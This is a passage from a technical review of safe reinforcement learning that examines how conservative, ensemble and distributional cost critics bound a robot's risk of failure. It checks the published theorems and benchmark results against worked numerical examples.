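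At the pillar, neither action passes, and 100 draws will almost certainly include both. The robot goes right because that action has the lower estimate, 0.15 against 0.45. The paper describes the bound from conservative Q-learning as a bound on a policy's expected value, which is an average over the actions the policy might choose. But the robot executes only one action, and the rule selects it for its low estimate. A later section measures how much harm this kind of selection does.

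### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The paper's main safety result, Theorem 1, concerns the probability of failure V_new after a policy update. With probability at least 1 − ω,

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The first term, χ, is the limit the designer chose. The second, ζ, accounts for the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from a finite number of samples, and it shrinks as that number grows.

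The last term accounts for the change of policy, because the critic's estimates concern states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. The algorithm limits each update by keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, below δ. The remaining factor, ε_C, is the largest average change in failure probability, in any state, from choosing an action by the new policy instead of the old one.

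The appendix gives γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400·ε_C. If ε_C is 0.1, the term is about 140, and the bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The term is below 1 only if ε_C is under about 0.0007 in every state. The proof establishes only that ε_C ≤ 2, which allows a term of about 2,800.

Only Δ can bring the bound back down. It is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage of the policy's actions, where an action's advantage is how much riskier it is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. At γ = 0.99 the theorem subtracts 100·Δ, so an overestimate of 0.01 lowers the bound by 1, and an underestimate of the same size raises it by 1. The theorem doesn't establish how large Δ is, and the proof assumes it is positive because of the extra term in the loss.

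The appendix does work out how large Δ must be for the new policy to stay within the limit:

Δ > 2·√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)·ζ

At the paper's settings, the first part is about 28. An advantage is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. A critic that outputs probabilities can therefore overestimate it by at most 2, which makes the condition impossible to meet. The paper derives a minimum value for α from this condition, but the formula contains a constant that depends on the unknown environment, and the experiments used α = 0.5.

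According to a third theorem, total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if the designer tightens χ over time. The proof drops the last two terms of Theorem 1. This step is valid only if Δ outweighs the policy-change term, so the theorem needs the same unmet condition. The result also depends on the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous measurements.

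The robot may still be perfectly safe even though the bound is vacuous. The proof also assumes that every executed action has passed the check, but the limit of 100 draws breaks this assumption. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is inaccurate, and argues that it holds for most of the rest of training in the experiments. The experiments can show that failure rates were low, but they don't establish why.

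### Fewer failures in five simulated tasks

The 2020 experiments used five simulated tasks. In two, a point-like agent and a car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and they failed if they spent 25 steps in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Every walking agent started from a controller that could already stand, because the task was otherwise too hard. Each method ran with four random seeds, and the main comparison used χ = 0.03.

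The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. The closest competitor replaced the conservative term with an ensemble of 20 separately trained critics. That agent and constrained policy optimisation also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training. Lower values of χ gave fewer failures and slower learning. These are real improvements in safety, although 50% is the best case and the experiments used only four seeds. But a low failure rate doesn't show that the critic's estimates were above the true probabilities of failure.

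Failures remained even at χ = 0. The paper attributes them mainly to the critic's approximation error early in training, which the theory doesn't account for precisely. An agent that starts without data also can't avoid every failure, because its critic learns to recognize failure only from examples. In the car task, the experimenters prefilled the buffer with 1,000 steps that they had labelled safe or unsafe. This reduced failures for every method, most of all for the conservative critic. When χ was above zero, average failures dropped below χ after about 500 episodes, which may be too late for a real robot.

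### Flat cost maps and the Uncertain Safety Critic

Pessimism can also make learning harder. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) object that conservative critics raise cost estimates over large regions, so that a dangerous action and a merely unfamiliar one look alike. The policy improves by following the critic's slope, the direction in which a small change of action lowers the estimated cost, so it cannot improve this way where the estimates are flat. Adding the same amount to every estimate would leave the slopes unchanged, but estimates that are all close to their maximum have little room to differ.

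Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, applies more conservatism where the critic seems uncertain. For each state-action pair in a training batch, it computes

u = gᵀ·(Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + cI)⁻¹·g

Here g lists how much the critic's output for that pair would change with each network parameter, the sum runs over the whole batch, and c is a small constant. u is large if the rest of the batch barely constrains the estimate for this pair. Because the sum includes the pair itself, u always lies between 0 and 1. It measures how unusual the pair is within its batch, which is related to, but not the same as, how much data the critic has seen nearby.

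The weight on the conservative term is log(1 + u), doubled if the pair's estimated cost is above the batch average. A pair with above-average estimated cost and u = 0.9 gets a weight of 1.28, while a pair with below-average estimated cost and u = 0.1 gets about 0.10. The single number α becomes a weight that differs about thirteenfold between these two pairs.

The conservative term compares the recorded action with actions drawn uniformly from everything the robot could do. As printed, the formula would lower the estimated cost of those alternatives and raise that of the recorded action, the reverse of the earlier method. The accompanying text instead describes a penalty for alternatives that look too safe, so either the formula or the text must be wrong. The paper's theorem is about the size of this penalty under different ways of drawing the alternatives, and doesn't establish whether the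 resulting estimates exceed the true cost.

The second mechanism, refinement, takes the most uncertain pairs in each batch and finds their nearest neighbours in the buffer. It averages the neighbours' costs, giving closer ones more weight, and trains the critic towards that average. Bethell and colleagues describe this as reducing epistemic uncertainty, but it adds no new information about the environment. If the robot has driven safely on both sides of an unexplored strip of floor, refinement makes the strip look safe, whether or not it contains a pillar. Like SafeOpt, refinement assumes that costs vary smoothly, but it has no equivalent of SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant that anyone could check.

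The evaluation covered six simulated tasks with five runs per method. All methods used the same basic learning algorithm, so the conservative critic here is a reimplementation, not the original agent. The table gives the average cost per episode during training.

| Task | Cost limit | Plain safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, 9 hazards | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
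| Car to goal, 20 hazards | 5.0 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| Car to button, easier | 5.0 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| Car to button, harder | 5.0 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching | 5.0 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| Running with a speed limit | 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The conservative critic had a lower average cost than the plain one in only two of the six tasks, partly because an agent can keep its cost low by not doing the task. In ten test episodes after training on the harder button task, the plain critic's agent never reached the button, while the conservative critic's agent succeeded in 80% of episodes and the Uncertain Safety Critic's in all of them. The Uncertain Safety Critic's clearest advantage is that it completed every navigation and reaching task in all its test episodes, but it exceeded the cost limit during training in four of the six tasks.

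The paper's main reported result is a reduction in safety violations of about 40%. The closest comparison in its text is on the easier button task, where the new method's cost was 6.02, 37% lower than the 9.50 of an agent with no safety mechanism. The conservative critic's cost on that task was lower still, at 5.57, though the spread between runs was far larger than the difference between the two methods.

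The other headline figure, an 83% lower error in the slopes of the cost map, comes from the car task with 20 hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, a reduction of 83% relative to the plain critic and 95% relative to the conservative one. This supports the claim that conservative training distorts slopes, at least in one task. It is less clear that it flattens them, because the conservative critic had the smallest error of the three on a separate measure of how well the map distinguishes hazardous from safe areas (0.04, against 0.08 for the new method). That result is hard to reconcile with a map that blurs those areas.

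Bethell and colleagues also plot the critic's prediction error against its uncertainty u. The error rises almost steadily with u, so u ranks predictions sensibly, which is enough for deciding where to apply more conservatism. They conclude that the uncertainty is well calibrated, but the plot doesn't show this, because the method never adds u to a predicted cost and so produces no bound whose coverage could be measured.

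### Training on recorded falls

Another way to raise the estimates is to change the data given to the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of time steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. The training labels are recorded outcomes, so one wrong estimate does not spread to earlier states as it does in a Bellman backup.

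Falls become rare as the robot improves, so the method stores steps that led to a fall separately and draws 80% of each training batch from them. This oversampling is meant to keep the critic calibrated, but it also raises the predicted probability of falling. If such steps make up 10% of the robot's experience, drawing them 80% of the time multiplies the odds of a fall by 36. A state with a true risk of 5% then gets an estimate of about 65%, ignoring the lower weight the method gives to later falls. For extra caution, the critic averages the most pessimistic 40% of predictions from five separate networks.

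Ju and colleagues trained this critic on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven terrain. It classified 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven terrain. These rates call for some caution because the same table reports an overall accuracy of only about 60%, which doesn't fit error rates this low. Still, the share of missed falls more than doubled on terrain the critic hadn't seen in training, despite two sources of deliberate pessimism. A fixed upward bias in the estimated probability of failure does not grow with the critic's error when the surroundings change.

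Disagreement between the five networks rose on unfamiliar terrain in the example runs, so it could supply a margin that grows there. But when an action looks unsafe, the method's filter changes it just enough to restore the predicted safety, and makes a smaller change when the networks disagree more. The robot therefore gets less correction where the critic's predictions are least certain, although the effect is probably slight at the paper's settings unless the critic's slope is very small.

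## Upper bounds from ensembles of cost critics

A margin that grows where the critic is likely to be wrong requires an estimate of the critic's uncertainty. The most common estimate is the disagreement among an ensemble of several critics that all learn the same cost from the same experience. Their estimates should be close together where there is enough data to determine the cost, and they spread out elsewhere because each network extrapolates differently.

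### Building the ensemble and combining its estimates

Without some source of variety, the critics would all be identical. The simplest source is to start each network from different random weights. Another is to train each on a different sample of the data. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) does both with five cost critics. At every update, each critic independently keeps each training example with probability 0.8. A third option, the random prior, adds the output of a fixed random network to each critic's output. The critic learns to cancel this addition where it has data, but the random part remains elsewhere.

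Nearly everything else is usually the same for all members: the recorded experience, the network architecture, the training algorithm and often the training targets.

To turn the estimates into an upper bound, most methods take the mean plus k standard deviations, and some take the maximum. The largest of n numbers can't be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above their mean, so with five critics and k = 2, the first bound is always at least as high as the second. Adding critics tends to raise the maximum, much as increasing k raises the first bound. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the largest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of five 1.16, and the largest of fifty about 2.25.

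Suppose five critics predict that a robot taking a certain route will have 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 collisions in an episode, respectively. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 1.41. With k = 2, the upper bound is 22.8, which is under the budget of 25, so the agent approves the route.

### When the critics share an error

If the true cost is 27, the agent has approved a route that breaks the budget. All five critics underestimated the cost by 5 to 9 collisions, and their spread of 1.41 gave little indication of the error.

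A larger k would have helped here, since any k above 3.54 puts the bound over 25. But if the five estimates had been 19.8, 19.9, 20, 20.1 and 20.2, with the same mean of 20 and true cost of 27, k would have to exceed 35 to do the same. If the critics agreed exactly, no value of k would be enough.

Suppose each critic's estimate is the true cost plus an error b that all the critics share and an error eᵢ of its own. The shared error shifts the mean by b but doesn't affect the standard deviation, because adding the same number to every estimate leaves their spread unchanged. So for any fixed k, a sufficiently negative b puts the upper bound, the mean plus k standard deviations, below the true cost.

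*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives how disagreement relates to error in panels of automated judges that score AI outputs, and the same formulas apply to critics. If each of J estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected squared disagreement is σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J. The expected squared error of the mean is σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). As ρ rises, disagreement falls and the error of the mean grows.

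The table applies this to five critics, each with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 collisions. The last column gives the k needed to restore the failure rate in the first row.

| Correlation between errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the mean | True cost above the bound at k = 2 | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.8% | 2 |
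| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 29% | 13.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 43% | 44.5 |

Setting k = 2 is cautious when the critics' errors are independent, but it fails in nearly a third of cases when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The agent can't tell these situations apart because it sees only how much the critics disagree, and they may also disagree little because they are accurate. Adding critics doesn't help much, since at a correlation of 0.9 the mean of a thousand critics would still have a typical error of 2.8. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that internal scores can't reveal a shared error without an external reference or further assumptions, and *CARE-VI* (2026) makes the same point about a pair of critics in reinforcement learning.

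Cost critics could share errors because of their data, architecture or training targets. If the robot has never driven into a corridor with a hidden step, none of the critics has data on the step. If the architecture makes a thin pillar look much like open floor, it does so for every critic. Hou and colleagues train all five critics on one target, computed from a separate cost network. If that network estimates the cost from the next state as 15 when it is really 22, all five critics learn the mistake. Hou and colleagues use disagreement only as a cautionary penalty during training, and write that agreement between critics doesn't certify that an action is safe.

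### Independent and shared training targets

The choice of targets also affects whether the margin works as intended, even relative to the ensemble's own mean. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) gives the central analysis for offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed data set and can't try anything new. Its critics estimate reward, so a pessimistic estimate is a low one. The signs are reversed below to suit costs.

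In the example with five critics, the estimates for the robot's next state range from 18 to 22. Suppose the current step costs 1, and ignore the discount for simplicity. With independent targets, each critic adds the step's cost to its own estimate, so the targets are 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23. The agent adds the margin only when it uses the estimates to choose actions. With shared pessimistic targets, the algorithm first computes the upper bound of 22.8 for the next state, then adds the step's cost and trains every critic towards 23.8.

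According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, shared targets were the usual choice in both offline and online methods. They remove the disagreement between critics that comes from the next state, though they look more cautious because each backup includes a margin. Suppose a familiar doorway leads to a corridor the robot has never entered. With independent targets, each critic backs up its own estimate for the corridor, so the estimates at the doorway spread out. If the targets are shared, the critics all learn the same value for the doorway, and the corridor affects only how high that value is.

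### How a pessimistic target can lower the bound

Raising a target normally raises a network's estimates around it, but can also lower some estimates. For example, when a straight line is fitted to two points, raising the right-hand point tilts the line and lowers its values to the left of the other point.

The theory of infinitely wide networks makes this exact. After training, critic i's estimates for the state-action pairs that follow the recorded ones are

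Qᵢ = C·(targets) + Δᵢ

The matrix of weights C determines how much each recorded target contributes to each estimate. It depends on the architecture and on where the data are, and some of its entries can be negative. Δᵢ is what remains of the critic's random initial output after training. When critics share their targets, only Δᵢ differs between them.

Repeated backups multiply everything by S = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, as long as this sum converges. For k = 1, the margins are then

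independent targets: standard deviation of (S·Δᵢ)

shared targets: S·(standard deviation of Δᵢ)

The independent margin is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. The shared margin multiplies standard deviations by S, which may have negative entries, so it can fall below zero. When it does, the supposed upper bound on cost is lower than the estimate without pessimism.

Suppose, for example, that the estimate at state A depends, with a weight of −0.8, on the target for a step that leads to state B. The leftover spread is 0.5 at A and 2 at B, and γ = 0.99. A shared target includes B's margin, which raises the target by 1.98 and lowers the estimate at A by 1.58. Adding A's own margin of 0.5 still leaves the bound 1.08 too low. With independent targets, B's spread carries over to A, and the sign of the weight doesn't affect the size of that contribution. If the leftovers at A and B are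 unrelated, the margin at A is √(0.5² + 1.58²), or about 1.66.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that such cases are easy to find. They simulated 1,000 small problems with random rewards and transitions, using linear critics, 25 recorded steps per problem and γ = 0.5, and discarded those in which the backups might diverge. In 221 of the rest, the shared margin had the wrong sign for at least one state-action pair. Because the problems were artificial, this shows that the fault can happen but not how common it is in real tasks.

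It didn't appear in another toy problem, where the agent moved steadily to the right along a line and the data had a gap in the middle. With independent targets, the estimates spread out wherever the agent still had to cross the gap and stayed close together beyond it, which is the desired pattern. Shared pessimistic targets gave a similar bound.

### What independent targets leave unsolved

Ghasemipour and colleagues say that ensembles with independent targets always give pessimistic estimates. These estimates are always pessimistic relative to the ensemble's mean, but not necessarily relative to the true value.

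By the paper's theorem, the mean cost estimate is S·C·(recorded costs), whatever the initial weights were. If the architecture generalises badly from the recorded costs, every critic shares the error, so it appears in the mean but not in the margin. The margin doesn't depend on the recorded costs, just as SafeOpt's σ doesn't depend on the measured costs.

The margin also depends on choices unrelated to the environment. Doubling the critics' initial outputs while keeping C the same would double every Δᵢ, and therefore the margin. Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks step by step in the toy problem with the gap. With the same data, the spread almost disappeared under the parameterisation used in the theorem but kept its shape under another. A value of k that gives good coverage for one network design therefore may not do so for another.

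### Benchmark results with separate critics

Ghasemipour and colleagues built an offline algorithm called MSG, which trains each critic on its own targets and trains the policy to maximise the mean of the critics' reward estimates minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. In the hardest tests, the agent learns from recordings of a simulated four-legged robot wandering through a maze and must reach a particular corner.

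On the two data sets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in the comparison. With four critics it scored 46.8 and 58.2. Switching to shared pessimistic targets changes only two lines of code, but it made the agent fail completely on the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. On easier running and hopping tasks, four critics with a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single critic. A shared minimum did as well as MSG with four critics, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 data sets. This drop fits the point about the maximum in the cost setting, since a larger ensemble makes the extreme estimate more extreme.

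Training with 64 separate critic networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. A faster design, in which the critics share every layer except the last, ran at 88% of single-critic speed but failed on the mazes for most settings. Because these critics share most of their weights, they probably share more of their errors too, although the experiment measured only performance.

Even with separate networks, the best version with 64 critics on five of the six maze data sets got its pessimism from both disagreement and a conservative training term like the one in the previous section. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a term necessary when the data contain only a narrow range of behaviour, because the critics then have no examples of poor actions to generalise from.

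The algebra also applies to cost, since reversing the sign of the reward turns a lower bound into an upper bound. Designers of cost ensembles therefore have good reason to avoid shared pessimistic targets. The benchmark scores apply less well to cost, because they reflect only how well the estimates ranked the actions, and because the experimenters chose the best settings by running the trained agents. Running them may not be safe on a real robot.

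### Four critics and k = 2 in offline safe learning

Guo and colleagues apply the formula directly to costs in their algorithm, DRCORL. It trains a generative diffusion model to imitate the behaviour in a fixed data set and keeps the new policy close to that behaviour. It also trains four cost critics and sets k = 2. During training, DRCORL averages the pessimistic cost over recorded states and compares the result with the budget. If the average is well below the budget, it updates the policy to increase reward. If the average is well above, it updates the policy to reduce cost. In between, it combines the two updates.

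Guo and colleagues report that their policies met the cost limit in all four tasks with simulated running robots, with final costs of 0.89, 0.00, 0.79 and 0.30 times the limit. None of the six competing methods met it in every task. It is hard to tell how much the ensemble contributed, because DRCORL also raises the critics' estimates during training and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits how far the policy can move into unfamiliar states. The preprint's ablations vary the cost limit and how strongly DRCORL keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but not k or the number of critics. The experiments also don't compare the bound with the true cost.

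The coefficient varies widely between methods. In *BCPPO*, the penalty is the ensemble's standard deviation multiplied by a constant from a formula for pricing financial options. With Hou and colleagues' default settings, this constant is about 0.002, roughly nine hundred times smaller than Guo and colleagues' k. The constant scales a penalty on the policy update, whereas k sets a bound, but ensemble theory doesn't establish which order of magnitude is right.

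### Does disagreement follow the error?

A fixed k could still work if disagreement were proportional to the actual error. Recent studies of deep reinforcement learning offer some related evidence, but only from critics that estimate reward.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten separate runs per task. In tasks where an agent's two critics disagreed more early in training, the final value estimates differed more between runs (R² = 0.77). Disagreement within a run is therefore a reasonable guide to how much the value estimates depend on chance. But the ten runs used the same algorithm, and an error common to all of them would not show up in either measure.

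*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) found that disagreement between critics generally shrinks during training, especially relative to the size of the estimates. The margin should shrink if the critics are becoming more accurate at the same pace, but if they are only converging on the same wrong answer, it disappears while the error remains. The paper also found that agents consistently performed worse when the settings for combining the critics were fixed than when the algorithm learned them during training. This is evidence against using one k for all tasks and stages, though the paper measured reward, not how often a bound held.

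Distinguishing accurate critics from critics that share an error requires comparing their estimates with costs the ensemble didn't produce. Gao and colleagues tested ordinary cost critics on fresh episodes. The same test would work for an ensemble's upper bound, but it requires driving the robot under the policy in question.

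## Critics that predict the distribution of costs

The critics described so far predict only an average cost. A robot that has no collisions in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth gets the same prediction as one that has 25 every time. A distributional critic predicts how likely each total is, so the agent can limit the CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α)·∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

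F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the value that the cost stays at or below with probability u. For α = 0.1 and 100 recorded episodes, the CVaR is the average of the ten highest episode costs. It is 25 for the steady robot and 250 for the other.

The CVaR is never below the mean, so limiting it resembles adding a margin to the predicted mean cost, but this margin reflects the spread of the predicted cost distribution rather than disagreement between ensemble members.

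### A Gaussian with a mean and a variance

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which several later methods extend. For each state-action pair, its critic estimates the mean Q and the variance V of the discounted cost. Suppose a step costs 1 and leads, with equal probability, to a state with a further cost of 5 or to one with a further cost of 13. Ignoring the discount, the total is 6 or 14, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4. In general, the Bellman target for the variance is

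average of [c² + 2γ·c·Q′ + γ²·(V′ + Q′²)] − Q²

where Q′ and V′ are the critic's estimates for the next state and action.

WCSAC then treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives the CVaR a simple formula:

CVaR_α = Q + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α]·√V

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For α = 0.1 the factor in square brackets is 1.755, so a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 give a CVaR of about 17.0. (*GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, restates the formula with Φ(α) in place of Φ⁻¹(α), which would give 23.8.)

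The true CVaR in the example is 14, the cost of the worst outcome, so the Gaussian value is 3 too high. When the cost is skewed, the Gaussian value can be far too low. The robot with 250 collisions in one episode out of ten has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 75. For α = 0.1, the formula gives a CVaR of 157, but the true value is 250. For α = 0.5, it gives 85, but the true value is 50. The fitted Gaussian also assigns a 37% probability to a negative number of collisions. So the formula isn't reliably pessimistic, even with a perfect mean and variance.

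*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used a Gaussian critic, because the agent needs the CVaR at every update and the formula for a Gaussian's CVaR is quick to compute. It concedes that a Gaussian has a single peak and light tails, but argues that this matters less when the penalty for a collision limits how bad an outcome can be. Such a limit doesn't help the robot much, because its discounted cost is capped at 100, which is forty times its budget of 2.5.

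### Learning quantiles instead

A quantile critic makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each state-action pair it outputs a list of costs, often 32, each for a different level τ between 0 and 1. It learns them by quantile regression, which penalises errors unequally. If the training target is x above the predicted τ-quantile, the loss is τ·x, and if it is x below, the loss is (1 − τ)·x. For τ = 0.9, an underestimate therefore costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, and the average loss is lowest when 10% of the targets lie above the prediction. (In practice, algorithms smooth the loss near zero.)

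The targets come from a standard Bellman backup. The algorithm multiplies each quantile of the next state by γ, adds the cost of the current step, and compares every predicted quantile with all of these targets. To estimate the CVaR, it averages the highest quantiles. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, round up the number to include, so with 32 quantiles and α = 0.1 they average the top four.

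*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gave WCSAC a critic of this kind and reported good control of risk. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reported less success with such a critic. The limit on the CVaR, here the average cost of the worst half of episodes, was 10 in two navigation tasks, but the measured values after training were 14.3 and 25.8. A different way of computing the CVaR, chosen because it is easier to optimise, reduced these to 9.0 and 13.0. This suggests that a flexible distribution isn't enough if the policy can't optimise against it reliably.

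### A long tail is not a sign of ignorance

The predicted distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, so its tail stays long near an erratic obstacle no matter how much data the critic is trained on. If neither the environment nor the policy is random, each route has only one possible cost, so a perfect critic's quantiles are all equal and the CVaR equals the mean. An imperfect critic that has learned to output equal quantiles also adds no margin above its mean estimate, even for a route missing from its training data.

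In an unfamiliar corridor, a quantile critic extrapolates its 32 costs in the same way as an ordinary critic extrapolates its single estimate. If the sensor readings resemble those on open floor, all 32 costs may be close to zero, and so will the average of the top four. They could also happen to be high. In either case, nobody has checked the predicted tail, so it can't be used to measure how wrong the prediction might be.

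Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) show in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the root mean squared error over all quantiles is δ, the error in the CVaR is at most δ/√α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 1, this bound is 3.2, which is more than the robot's discounted limit. If δ were known, lowering the limit by δ/√α would keep the true CVaR within the original limit.

But calculating δ requires the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues therefore leave the limit unchanged and argue that δ is small in practice because the training loss quickly becomes small. This is weak evidence because the critic helps produce its own targets, and the loss can be small even when those targets are wrong.

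### Why rare costs are hard to learn

The upper quantiles matter most for safety, and the critic has the least data for them. Only about 5 of 1,000 outcomes lie above the 0.995-quantile, so a few more or fewer accidents can change the estimate greatly.

A fixed set of quantiles can miss rare accidents. With 32 evenly spaced levels, the highest is 0.984. Suppose a route has a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 200 otherwise. All 32 quantiles are correctly zero, so the CVaR computed from them is also zero, although the true mean is 2 and the true CVaR for α = 0.1 is 20. In this case the quantile critic is less cautious than an accurate critic of the mean.

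Implicit quantile networks, which Keswani and colleagues use, take the level τ as an input and train on randomly drawn levels, so they have no fixed highest level. But they can't make up for accidents missing from the data. After 100 trips along the same route, there is a 37% chance that the robot has not had an accident, in which case all the recorded costs are zero. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs. The critic then trains on accidents more often, but this also makes them appear more common than they are, as with the oversampled falls in the walking-robot study.

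### The tail over whole episodes

An unsafe policy could still meet the cost limit even with a perfect distributional critic, because the critic predicts the cost from a given state onwards. Suppose that the robot's 250 collisions all happen in one of ten equally likely floor layouts, and that it can see the layout at the start. The layout then determines the cost, so the correct CVaR is 0 in nine layouts and 250 in the tenth. WCSAC's training objective, as McCarthy and colleagues restate it, averages the critic's CVaR over states before comparing it with the limit. The average over these starting states is 25, which is within the limit, while the CVaR over episodes is 250. This average is never more than the CVaR over all episodes, and is often less.

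Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution over complete episodes, running each trained policy 100 times. They tested five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, on up to three navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. Training with a quantile critic and a CVaR penalty did not solve the problem. On the simplest task, reward fell towards zero as the penalty on cost increased, but the CVaR stayed above about 130.

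Three other kinds of stricter constraint failed in the same way, so the critic's tail estimates may not be the cause. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may be where the robot has to go. On two running and hopping tasks, agents with quantile critics brought the CVaR within budget at a good reward, but so did agents that limited only the mean cost and trained with a lower budget.

### ORAC: cautious about chance, optimistic about the unknown

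Capturing ignorance as well as chance requires several distributional critics. McCarthy and colleagues use such an ensemble in their algorithm, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic). In the navigation tasks, ORAC has five quantile critics with different initial weights. At each quantile level, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five predictions. The standard deviation represents ignorance, but it has the weaknesses of ensemble disagreement described in the previous section. Chance is represented by the spread of the predictions across levels.

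One might expect ORAC to add the disagreement to the predicted cost, but it subtracts it:

optimistic quantile = mean − β_C × standard deviation

The average of the highest optimistic quantiles is a lower bound on the CVaR. ORAC uses this bound only to choose exploratory actions, shifting the policy's usual action in the direction that raises an optimistic estimate of reward and lowers the bound. Policy updates use the CVaR without the optimistic adjustment, which gives a pessimistic estimate of cost under randomness. During exploration, the adjustment treats uncertainty from limited data optimistically and so lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

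ORAC is optimistic because a cautious agent may never discover a safe route. McCarthy and colleagues show this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5 and α = 0.05. A short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, while a longer one always costs 4. With a 10% chance of a guard, the short path's mean cost of 3.8 is within the limit, but its CVaR is 20. WCSAC learned to take the long path in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. With a 15% chance of a guard, WCSAC learned to take it in 60% of runs and ORAC in 100%.

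The differences were smaller in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each algorithm trained with ten random seeds, and the table shows results from 100 test episodes per seed. The CVaR limit was 10, and WCSAC used the calculation that is easier to optimise.

| Task | α | WCSAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC reward | ORAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| Reach a goal | 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
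| Press a button | 0.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Press a button | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

All the differences in CVaR between the two methods are smaller than the spread between runs. These results are much better than those of Tetteh and Fleming, but McCarthy and colleagues used shorter episodes with a longer simulation time step, and averaged over the worst half or quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth. In a third test, managing a building's energy use through power cuts, both methods kept the CVaR at about 700, below the limit of 720, and ORAC earned more reward.

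ORAC was sensitive to its settings in ablations. McCarthy and colleagues tried five combinations of the coefficients for reward and cost optimism on the button task with α = 0.5. Only the combination from the main experiments kept the CVaR below 10, and the other four gave values between 10.3 and 14.3, although with only four seeds each. They say that ORAC aims for a safe policy at the end of training and doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

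### COX-Q: dropping the lowest quantiles

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) designed COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning), presented in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, to control costs during exploration too. It also uses five quantile critics, but it pools all the predicted quantiles, sorts them, and can drop the lowest ones before computing the training target. This counteracts the tendency of cost critics to underestimate. If the pooled values are eight zeros, a 2 and a 20, dropping the two lowest raises the average from 2.2 to 2.75. If all the values are zero, dropping some changes nothing, so the correction doesn't help where every critic wrongly predicts zero cost.

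COX-Q drops quantiles only in its running tasks, where it is set to drop five. In the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues found that dropping too many could hinder learning, so they drop none and update the policy with a CVaR-based upper bound on cost, as in WCSAC.

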